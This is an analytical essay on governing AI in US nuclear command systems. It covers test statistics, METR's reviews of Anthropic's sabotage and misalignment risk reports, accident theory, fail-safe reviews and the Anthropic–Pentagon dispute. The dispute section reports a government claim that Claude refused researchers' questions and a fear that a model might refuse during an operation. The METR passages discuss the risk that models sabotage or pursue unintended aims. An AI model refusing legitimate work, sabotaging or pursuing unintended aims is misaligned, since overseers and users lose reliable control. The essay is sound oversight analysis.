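If a component fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a tester needs about 3 ÷ p trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than p.

| Failure rate per trial | Failure-free trials needed |
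|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

The last row is more realistic than it looks. If a classifier judged 10,000 ambiguous events a year with no other safeguard, a limit of one failure in 10 million years would allow one mistake in 100 billion events.

The same formula shows how little we can conclude from the historical record. No accidental nuclear launch is known to have occurred in about 65 years of missiles on alert. Even if the risk had been the same every year, that record would only support a rate below 3 ÷ 65, or about 1 in 22 a year.

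Thirty million half-hour exercises with real officers would take about 1,700 years if one team ran them without a break. At one second per trial, 1,000 computers could run as many tests of the software alone in less than nine hours.

The main obstacle for software is therefore making the trials representative, rather than running enough of them. The formula works only if the trials resemble the real events, in the right proportions, and 30 million variations on one simulated attack do not. Suppose 1 real event in a million is of a kind the simulator's designers never imagined, and the model gets every one of those wrong. Its true failure rate is then at least ten times higher than 1 in 10 million, but no amount of testing in that simulator will reveal it. The rising moon caused this kind of failure in the Greenland radar.

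The calculation is even less reliable if someone attacks the model. Random trials estimate how often the model fails on typical inputs, but an attacker will search for an input that makes it fail and then use it. Engineers must also start the trials over whenever they change the model, unless they can show that the change could not have affected the result.

### What outside reviewers can establish

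If testing is not enough, certifiers need other evidence about how a model behaves and how its developer controls it. The best public example comes from METR, a group that evaluates the most capable general-purpose AI systems. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that two of its Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave the reviewers unredacted drafts.

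Such reviews have since become more common and more critical. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research was very low.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarized that METR doubted the method but agreed that the risk was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling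 out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

This is progress, since an outside group saw confidential evidence and published its disagreements, but it falls far short of nuclear certification. A best guess that a model is safe is much weaker than a finding that it meets a set of requirements. If a model is safe mostly because it is not very capable, the argument for its safety weakens each time the model becomes more capable. Nuclear use would require an argument that holds for as long as the component stays in service.

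Secrecy also limits what the public can learn from such reviews. Evidence withheld from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the public version of a later METR study, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, left out some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. A nuclear certifier with security clearances could insist on seeing everything, but full access would not provide the missing methods.

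METR asked whether general-purpose models might act against their developers' wishes, which is a different question from whether a classifier will misread a radar track. Its doubts should therefore count heavily against certifying a language model for a critical role, but much less against certifying a small program that performs one task.

### What could pass

An AI component has the best chance of certification if other equipment strictly limits what it can do. The software manual describes such a limit for ordinary software. A small device sits between the main processor and the function that readies a weapon, and checks for a regular "keep alive" message. If the message stops, the device switches off every critical function. The device is simple enough to verify thoroughly, so less depends on the complicated software around it.

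A small conventional program could control how an AI model's output is used. It might let a warning classifier add a note to an officer's screen but prevent it from removing a detection or sending a message to another command post. Under the manual, nuclear critical software can already send status data over a one-way link to other programs, which developers may update often because those programs cannot send anything back. An AI model that predicts faulty parts for maintenance could receive this data. The one-way link would protect the weapon's software, but a technician could still follow bad advice from the model.

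Formal verification, or mathematical proof, can cover every possible input, which testing cannot. Engineers could prove that the small controlling program never deletes a detection, whatever the model produces. They can also prove some properties of small neural networks, such as that slight noise in a particular signal will not change its label. They cannot prove that a language model always writes an accurate summary, because nobody can define "accurate summary" precisely enough for a proof. According to Hays, DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme aims to certify how AI systems behave in unfamiliar or hostile settings. He considers this certification essential before anyone trusts AI systems when the stakes are so high.

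Diverse backups reduce the amount of testing needed. Showing that one component fails less than once in a million trials takes 3 million trials without a failure. Two independent components that each fail less than once in 1,000 trials offer the same protection, and each needs only 3,000 trials without a failure. But tests alone would need about 3 million joint trials to show that the two rarely fail together, so the case for independence has to come mostly from the design. A backup with hand-written rules is especially useful because it is unlikely to share a neural network's mistakes.

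Certifiers should treat every retrained model as a new component and repeat all the tests, including those with operators. The verifier should keep its test cases secret, as the Air Force already requires for its most sensitive software. Otherwise a developer could train the model on them, and a high score would mean very little. After the tests, the new version could run on live data for several months, with its output going only to evaluators, while officers kept using the old one. If the two versions produced different results for an event, engineers would find out why before replacing the old version. The old version should remain installed afterwards, and crews should practise switching back to it.

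## Who checks the operators: reviews, legislatures and suppliers

A certified component can still fail if the organisation using it skips drills or hides mistakes. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether good management can prevent such failures, and the history of US nuclear forces is one of the best tests.

### Can a good organisation prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however careful the staff are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each event quickly triggers the next, so operators have little time to step in before small faults combine into a disaster.

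Perrow also thought that managers of such systems face contradictory demands. They need people on the spot who can improvise when the system's complexity produces a surprise, but they also need strict central rules, because in a tightly coupled system a wrong improvisation spreads before anyone can correct it.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations. Leaders of such organisations put safety first, duplicate important equipment and people, and learn from mistakes. Constant training gives everyone the same habits, so managers can trust junior staff to act alone. On a carrier, for example, even a low-ranking sailor can stop a landing.

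The two theories differ most on redundancy. The Berkeley researchers saw a second check as a way to build a reliable system out of unreliable parts. Perrow pointed out that each added check also makes the system more complex and can create a new way to fail.

### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared both theories with the records of US nuclear forces, many of them newly declassified. He chose a hard test for Perrow's theory. The military had money, discipline and strong reasons to prevent an accident, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred.

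Several of his cases come from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 25 October 1962 a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook what was probably a bear for an intruder climbing the fence, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired it wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

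Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit the Tampa area in Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. The Air Force had hurriedly added this radar to the warning network during the crisis to cover Cuba, so an attempt to improve warning led to a false alarm. Seventeen years later a test scenario again got into the live warning system, which suggests that the organisation had not learned much from the first mistake.

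Sagan's most striking example of dangerous redundancy is from Greenland. The Air Force worried that if the warning radar at Thule went silent, nobody would know whether the cause was a Soviet attack or a broken cable, so it kept a B-52 bomber in the air nearby to check on the base. In January 1968 the bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from Thule with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

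If there had been a nuclear blast, the radar and its communications would probably have gone dead, the bomber would not have answered, and the sensors built to detect a blast would have reported it. Every check would have pointed to a Soviet attack. Sagan found no sign that the planners had considered that the bomber could cause the false warning it was there to prevent.

Secrecy and self-interest made it harder to learn from these events. Units had reasons to keep embarrassing incidents out of their reports, and commanders could describe a near-accident as proof that the safeguards worked. Strong discipline, which the Berkeley researchers valued, could also lead people to put loyalty to their unit ahead of honest reporting. Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow more than the high-reliability school.

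One weakness of his conclusion is that Perrow's theory is hard to disprove. Any accident supports it, and a long period without one may only mean that the accident has not happened yet. The safeguards stopped every one of these incidents before a nuclear explosion, which the Berkeley researchers could fairly count as a success. Sagan's findings about reporting are stronger because they do not depend on predicting an accident. Under either theory, an organisation that conceals its near-accidents cannot know how safe it is.

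In a 2004 article about guards at nuclear sites, Sagan added that people may work less carefully when they know that others are checking too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one inspector catches 90% of faults. Two equally careful inspectors working independently would catch 99%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 65%, together they catch about 88% (1 − 0.35²), which is worse than one inspector alone.

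The same could happen if an officer assumes that an AI model has checked a report, while the model's developer assumes that the officer will. AI can also worsen both of Perrow's conditions, by adding software whose behaviour is hard to trace and by speeding up the steps before and after it. Institutions have more control over the speed, because they can require a pause between steps even when they cannot fully explain how the software behaves.

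### Who is responsible for US NC3

An outside reviewer of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) first has to find out who is responsible for each part. In outline, the work is split as follows:

| Organisation | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Strategic Command | Leads the NC3 enterprise as a whole and sets its operational needs |
| NC3 Enterprise Center, part of Strategic Command | Helps the commander plan and coordinate the system |
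| The Pentagon's acquisition office | Oversees the programmes as one portfolio |
| Air Force, Navy and Space Force | Buy, maintain and run most of the equipment |

This is an improvement on having no overall lead, but the commander who leads the enterprise does not control all the budgets and contracts. Hays argues that this split makes it harder to integrate the parts and agree on priorities. Modernisation must also fit the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and forces from all the services in one network, and that plan has its own problems. In an April 2025 report that Hays cites, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) stated that further progress on the plan depended on a comprehensive framework. In 2018 GAO had reported that the Pentagon needed to define more clearly the roles and responsibilities in the nuclear enterprise and how its organisations would work together.

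Even a complete chart of NC3 would omit many important systems outside it. Shanahan points out that the fullest official descriptions neglect a "staggering number" of these networks, platforms and sensors. AI tools on those networks may escape nuclear oversight altogether.

In 2014, after scandals that included the cheating at Malmstrom, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel said that earlier Pentagon reviews had lacked clear follow-up. According to a Pentagon transcript, officials had carried out recommendations without assessing whether they worked. Hagel created a group of senior leaders to oversee the nuclear enterprise and told the Pentagon's cost and programme analysts to report monthly on the status and effect of each change.

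The Department of Defense Inspector General later evaluated these arrangements. The inspectors thought that formal responsibilities for nuclear weapons and their command systems were properly aligned, but found "gaps, seams, and overlaps" caused by poor coordination between departments. Officials rarely documented how they made decisions, including those about risk, and nobody had written Hagel's new group into the rules.

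The lack of documentation is especially worrying for AI. If a program office accepts a neural network that does not meet a certification rule, a later reviewer will want to know who accepted the risk, on what evidence and for which use. If there is no record, the next office that wants an exception may see this one as a precedent.

### The 1992 fail-safe review

A fail-safe review is a broad examination of how a state's nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The model for such reviews is an American one from the end of the Cold War. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set it up at the urging of Senator Sam Nunn, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired its committee.

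NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes how the committee worked. Three working groups and five study groups supported it. To stay independent, the committee took briefings from leading experts outside government, had teams argue against its conclusions, and took account of dissenting views. Its mandate covered both halves of the always/never rule and measures to reduce the risk of war through accident or misinterpretation.

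*Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) reports that the committee called for more than 50 steps. The public can trace one of them, coded locks on missile submarines, fairly well. The Pentagon mentioned plans for the locks in its 1994 nuclear policy review and its 1995 annual statement, and the Navy had fitted them by 1997.

Much less is known about the other steps. One study group considered devices that could destroy a missile after launch, which might save a city if the launch was a mistake. It looked at five versions, including one that two countries would operate together. Very little is public about what it recommended or what the Pentagon did in response. The same is true of most of the proposed changes to command and control, although the Pentagon took steps to clarify procedures for launch messages. A paragraph on reducing risks with China is entirely classified.

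Some of this secrecy is necessary, since a list of weaknesses in the launch system would help an enemy. But the Pentagon could publish how many recommendations it accepted, rejected and completed while revealing very little. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether a review led to 50 improvements or only a few.

### The review that Congress ordered

Congress ordered a new review in the defence act for fiscal year 2022, three decades after the first. The law requires the defence secretary to provide for an independent review of the "safety, security, and reliability" of the nuclear systems it covers, conducted in a similar way to the 1992 committee's review. The Biden administration said the review would cover nuclear weapons, NC3, and the systems that detect and assess an attack.

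Accounts differ on how independent the law required the reviewers to be. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* says the law required an independent federal advisory committee, but the passage Andreasen quotes requires only an independent review in a similar manner. Federal advisory committees normally have to disclose their charter and members, even when they meet in secret. The Pentagon could satisfy a looser requirement with a group the public knows almost nothing about.

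The results were due in autumn 2024. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the reviewers finished that year and that Congress received a briefing. Neither the Pentagon nor Congress appears to have published any findings, even in the heavily redacted form of the 1992 report. It is therefore unclear whether the reviewers examined AI, what they recommended, or whether anyone is following up. Andreasen expected the next president to handle the follow-up and wanted later reviews to become routine.

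The Trump administration's main nuclear review in 2026 instead concerns how many strategic weapons the country needs and whether to add shorter-range ones, according to *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026). The Pentagon's policy office and Strategic Command are conducting it themselves. That is a normal way to plan forces, but it does not replace a review by outsiders looking for ways the organisation might fail.

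NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for a new round of reviews designed with AI in mind. In it, Isabelle Williams argues that earlier safety reviews assumed that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgment stays central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. AI weakens all three assumptions. Williams also wants reviewers to examine intelligence, targeting and cyber operations as well as the command system.

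A wider scope is sensible but could make a review unmanageable. Reviewers could instead start with a few important outputs, such as an attack assessment or a list of options for the president, and trace each one back through every program and person that contributed to it. This would reveal AI that officials had not thought of as part of the nuclear system, and places where two supposedly separate checks depended on the same model.

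No nuclear-armed state other than the United States is known to have completed a fail-safe review, though a government could have done so in secret. NTI and its partners have promoted the idea since 2020. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, a collection of documents from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, lists workshops with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain, but no completed review outside the United States. In February 2026, 75 senior figures called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards.

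A fail-safe review needs no treaty, negotiation or verification, so a government can begin one even when relations with its rivals are terrible. But a secret review gives those rivals no reassurance. A government could offer some by announcing that it had held a review, who led it and what kinds of system it covered.

### What legislatures can do

A legislature controls the budget and can demand documents and question officials under oath. A review committee usually lacks these powers. US law already gives Congress regular information about nuclear forces. FedLexGraph's *CHAPTER 24*, a copy of part of the US Code, requires a briefing by 15 March each year on the strategy, plans and options for using nuclear weapons. Officials must also assess the command and control system in every even-numbered year.

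Those assessments are useful, but the officials who write them are responsible for the systems they assess. Few members of Congress have the time or technical staff to challenge a classified briefing on a neural network, and they cannot discuss it with outside experts who lack clearances. Oversight can then consist of attending briefings without testing the claims made in them.

Congress can make such duties harder to ignore by withholding money until officials carry them out. The defence act for fiscal 2025 required annual briefings on how the government was carrying out the recommendations of a commission on US nuclear strategy. A year later, the negotiators' version of the next defence act proposed withholding some Pentagon funds until officials had given the first briefing. Congress could likewise withhold a small sum from an office's administrative budget until lawmakers received a list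 of the fail-safe review's recommendations and the status of each.

A permanent reviewer would be better still. Since 1988 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency, has overseen safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. It cannot order changes, but the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject its formal recommendations. A similar board for NC3 would need a classified version of that process and a short public summary. Its members should serve fixed terms and have their own technical staff, and none should have recently run the programmes under review. The main risk is that members would adopt the assumptions of the people they oversee, so Congress should still bring in a new outside team every few years.

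### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Government laboratories and contractors built most nuclear equipment to the military's specifications, but the most capable language models come from a few companies that sell mostly to businesses and the public. Each supplier decides how to train its model, which requests the model should refuse and what customers may do with it. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, clashed over those decisions.

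Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations can go ahead.

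The argument intensified over a hypothetical nuclear attack. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that a senior Pentagon official had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. A defence official said Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic denied that he had said this and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

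No public record of the conversation settles who is right. If a tool did require a call to its supplier during a missile attack, the Pentagon would be right to reject it, because the missile's flight might last only half an hour. But the scenario is a poor test of the two restrictions Anthropic wanted, because neither mentions missile defence, and purpose-built software, not a language model, would normally guide the interceptors.

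On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred its products from Pentagon contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

- **California, 27 August:** a federal judge ruled for Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the judge found that one designation broke the statute and was also unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system.
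- **Washington, D.C., 25 September:** an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. This one rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

The government told the appeals court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared deaths if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law did not require malice, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

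Other details favour Anthropic. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the company had later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The court still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Mondaq adds that the Pentagon had failed to follow procedures the law required before the exclusion, which the court treated as a harmless error. The majority also found that the order responded to a refused contract term, not to the company's public advocacy.

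By 13 November Anthropic had challenged the ruling. The exclusion remained in force, so the Pentagon could still order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon work. The California injunction still blocked the other designation.

### Supplier limits and elected control

Neither court had to decide who should set limits on AI in nuclear systems. The case for elected control is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not a company's chief executive. A company could also change its terms if it got a new owner or was offered a larger contract. If safety depended on those terms, it could be lost without a public decision.

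The case for letting suppliers set limits is that they often know most about how their products fail. An engineer can tell the army that a bridge won't carry a tank without overruling the army. Anthropic's doubt about autonomous weapons was partly a technical claim like this, about reliability. Its objection to mass surveillance was more a judgment about which uses are acceptable, and elected lawmakers have a stronger claim than suppliers to decide that.

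However, a use can fall under "all lawful purposes" without elected lawmakers having approved it. US law contains very little about AI advice on nuclear weapons, apart from a statement of policy in the 2025 defence act. Where Congress has set no rule, the phrase mostly leaves the choice to the executive branch, which is also the customer. The best place for a lasting limit is a statute that binds every supplier and every administration. Until Congress passes one, a contract term may be the only written safeguard, though it is a weak one.

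A supplier can affect a nuclear system in several ways, and they call for different precautions:

| Supplier's power | What could go wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Setting terms of use | The two sides disagree after officers have come to depend on the tool | Agree on each nuclear use in writing before deployment |
| Training the model to refuse some requests | It refuses a valid request in a crisis, or accepts one that officials expected it to refuse | Test refusals in realistic exercises and keep a procedure that works without the model |
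| Sending updates | The model's behaviour changes without a new review | Run a fixed copy on government computers that the supplier cannot reach |
| Ending service | The tool disappears before a tested replacement is ready | Secure the right to keep using the fixed copy for a set period |

These precautions would address most of the Pentagon's legitimate concerns without punishing a company for stating a limit. A model's refusal might stop an unlawful request, but it would still not be a reliable safeguard, because a user could often get the same help by rewording the request or using another supplier's model. The duty to refuse should stay with named officers, who can explain their reasons and answer for them.

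The Pentagon must also be free not to buy a product whose terms it dislikes, but that is very different from barring contractors from using the company's products in Pentagon work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling could let the government use a law traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operations.

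That could make suppliers less candid. A company that finds its model unreliable in some nuclear task ought to report this at once. But if it thinks the Pentagon might treat the warning as a refusal to cooperate, it has a reason to keep quiet, much as the units in Sagan's study did. Congress could reduce this problem by prohibiting the exclusion of suppliers for reporting safety defects, while leaving the Pentagon free to stop using the defective product.

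Suddenly excluding a supplier also creates a technical risk. The Pentagon's deadline for ending all work with Anthropic was 30 September, about seven months after the designation. That is enough time to replace a program that drafts routine memos, but an office that had to replace a model inside a certified nuclear system might feel pressure to skip some of the tests.

### The gap the roundtable found

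The Federation of American Scientists reported that participants at its February 2026 roundtable thought the most immediate gap in governance was institutional. Testing, norms and communication between specialists were developing more slowly than the proposed uses of AI. Participants described a "translation problem" in which policymakers often do not know enough about current models to write precise rules, and AI developers often do not know enough about nuclear operations to predict how their models would behave there.

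This diagnosis fits the Anthropic dispute. "Fully autonomous weapon" and "all lawful purposes" are both too vague for an engineer to know what a system may do during a missile warning. The roundtable advised specifying the system, the nuclear function it would affect and the human role before arguing about the risk. A contract written that way might allow a model to summarise maintenance reports but forbid it to rank targets. Both sides could then tell whether someone had broken the contract.

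The participants were sceptical about copying the institutions that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count uranium and plutonium, but no comparable quantity shows when an AI system becomes dangerous, and companies rather than governments build most of the systems. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes smaller steps, including regular technical briefings, joint exercises in which experts attack a system, and channels for reporting incidents.

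It also aims to prevent function creep, in which a tool gradually moves from support work into more sensitive decisions. Suppose the Air Force approves a model that predicts when missile parts will fail. Planners start using its forecasts to estimate how many missiles will be ready next month. In a crisis, someone adds the estimate to a briefing on the president's options. Nobody has changed the software, so a rule that requires a new review only after a software change would not apply.

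The Federation's firebreaks would help only if someone noticed that a tool had reached one. A practical rule would be to approve each tool for a named use and require a new review whenever it gains a new data source, group of users or recipient for its output. Auditors could check the access logs for all three. Because this rule would be a nuisance for harmless changes, officials should have a quick way to approve those and save the full review for anything closer to warning, planning or launch.

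The Federation does not specify who should receive incident reports or what protection the people who file them should have. American aviation offers a good precedent. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported mistakes to a programme run by NASA, the space agency, rather than to the aviation regulator, which can punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

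A nuclear version would have to be classified, and it could not offer immunity for deliberate misconduct. It should collect failures and also near misses, such as a false claim in an AI summary that an officer noticed in time. The analyst whose chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo might have been more willing to report an earlier, smaller error to such a programme than to a commander. The programme should send its findings to the certifiers, the supplier and the other commands that use the same model, since a defect in one copy is probably present in every copy.

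The number of reports would be a misleading measure of safety, since a unit may file many because it is honest or none because it is hiding its mistakes. Reviewers could test a unit's honesty by planting a few harmless errors in exercises and counting how many it reports. If commanders were rewarded for low totals, units would soon go back to not reporting mistakes, the problem Sagan found.

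## State promises to keep humans in control

A government's rivals see little of the reviews, laws and contracts that restrain it from inside, so they have to rely mainly on what it promises in public. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now spoken in favour of keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, calls this a "broad but loose consensus". Each state chose its own words, and some promises would allow uses of AI that others restrict.

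### What each state has said

The United States, Britain and France made the most far-reaching promise in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises these three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. The joint paper commits the three to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. Earlier that summer, Britain had said it would keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. France referred back to the joint promise in its report to the 2026 review conference.

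In October 2022, the Biden administration repeated the promise of a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 still promises, "in all cases", a human in the loop "for informing and executing" those decisions, but it drops the words "all actions critical to". The change may only be tidier drafting, but read strictly, the older text requires a person at every critical action, while one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the newer text. The difference matters because the head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, as Kimball (2026) notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

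China's clearest statement came in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A Chinese white paper on arms control, published a year later, says that humans must bear "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. That sentence covers more types of weapons but does not mention nuclear weapons.

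Russia took longer to state a position. In October 2025 Su and colleagues still counted it among the states without a clear official one. In its report to the 2026 conference, Russia wrote that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" and called this approach an "immutable constant". The statement describes a practice but does not promise to continue it. The commander of Russia's missile forces had been more guarded in December 2024. He said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because even AI for routine tasks was not fully worked out, a reason that would no longer apply once the technology improved.

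India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan says it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle.

Israel and North Korea have made no comparable promise. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, which makes it difficult to explain who controls them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces allows pre-emptive use. It also provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may mean that officers would follow standing orders, and there is no good public evidence that a machine would launch the strike. But the provision is still contrary to the aim of the other states' promises, which is to keep humans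 in control.

### Three cases

The differences are easiest to see by applying each promise to three imaginary systems: an AI that launches missiles when it detects an attack, an AI that judges whether an attack is under way, and an AI that drafts the president's list of options.

| Formula | AI launches | AI assesses an attack | AI drafts options |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The decision to use" (Biden and Xi, 2024) | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed |
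| "Informing and executing" (US, Britain, France, 2022) | Ruled out | Allowed with human control and involvement | Allowed with human control and involvement |
| "All relevant weapons systems" (China, 2025) | Ruled out if nuclear weapons are "relevant" | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| "Decisive role" (Russia, 2026) | Inconsistent with the stated practice | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" (India, 2026) | Ruled out | Unclear | Unclear |
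| "Employment decisions" (Pakistan) | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed |

Even the first column has a loophole, because the Biden and Xi formula does not specify when a human must make the decision. A leader could switch on an automatic system during a crisis, as Soviet leaders could with Perimeter, and claim to have made the decision then. The word "executing" closes most of this loophole, because it also requires a person to take part when the order is carried out.

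The second case exposes a bigger weakness in the narrow formulas. Suppose a president ordered retaliation because a single model's output indicated that 200 missiles were on their way. A human would have decided to use nuclear weapons, so the United States would have kept the promise Biden made with Xi, even if the missiles did not exist. The promise would also be kept in the third case, since a president who picks from a machine-written list still makes the decision.

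The word "informing" brings both cases within the promise, but the promise does not specify how much a person has to do. An officer who glanced at the AI's verdict and passed it on might count as "involved". A human was also in the loop for the mistaken report about the Chinese ship's cargo. The three governments have not said which actions are "critical" either. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" helps little, because it concerns weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets, and a summary of intelligence reports has no obvious equivalent.

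Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants to go further and ban the use of AI-assisted software to choose nuclear targets, both in war plans and during a nuclear conflict. None of the seven states has promised that. The scope of such a ban would also be hard to define, since machine learning already sorts some of the images used for targeting.

### Section 1638

Congress wrote its own version into section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. It is now US policy that AI "should not compromise" certain safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key. Failing to stop a machine does not count, so the policy rules out a system with a human only "on the loop", meaning one that would launch unless a person intervened.

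The section has little legal force. It is a statement of policy that says what "should" happen, and it neither sets a penalty nor withholds money. An official who ignored it would face questions in Congress but would probably not have broken a rule that a court could enforce. The quoted principle also covers only the execution of the president's decision. An AI system could assess an attack or draft options without violating it, so on this point Congress asked for less than the executive branch had already promised.

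An earlier bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have been stronger. Members of both chambers introduced it in 2023, and it would have banned the use of federal money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system". A spending ban binds officials directly, because they may not spend money that Congress has denied them. The bill did not become law, and it too dealt only with the launch. Section 1638 was the only act of Congress on the Arms Control Association's list of commitments when the association last reviewed the list, in July 2026.

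Congress could fix both weaknesses by changing "should" to "shall" and barring the Pentagon from funding any AI tool for attack assessment or nuclear options until it specifies in writing what a person must check.

### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, an effort led by Mexico. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that humans keep control and oversight of these systems, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Such resolutions carry political weight but are not legally binding.

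None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. A broader resolution on military AI won much more support, as the table shows. The First Committee is the Assembly's disarmament committee, where members vote before the full Assembly does.

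| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, First Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Military AI, First Committee, 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command, First Committee, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| AI in nuclear command, full Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

Only Russia and North Korea opposed the broader resolution on military AI in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American objection that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology.

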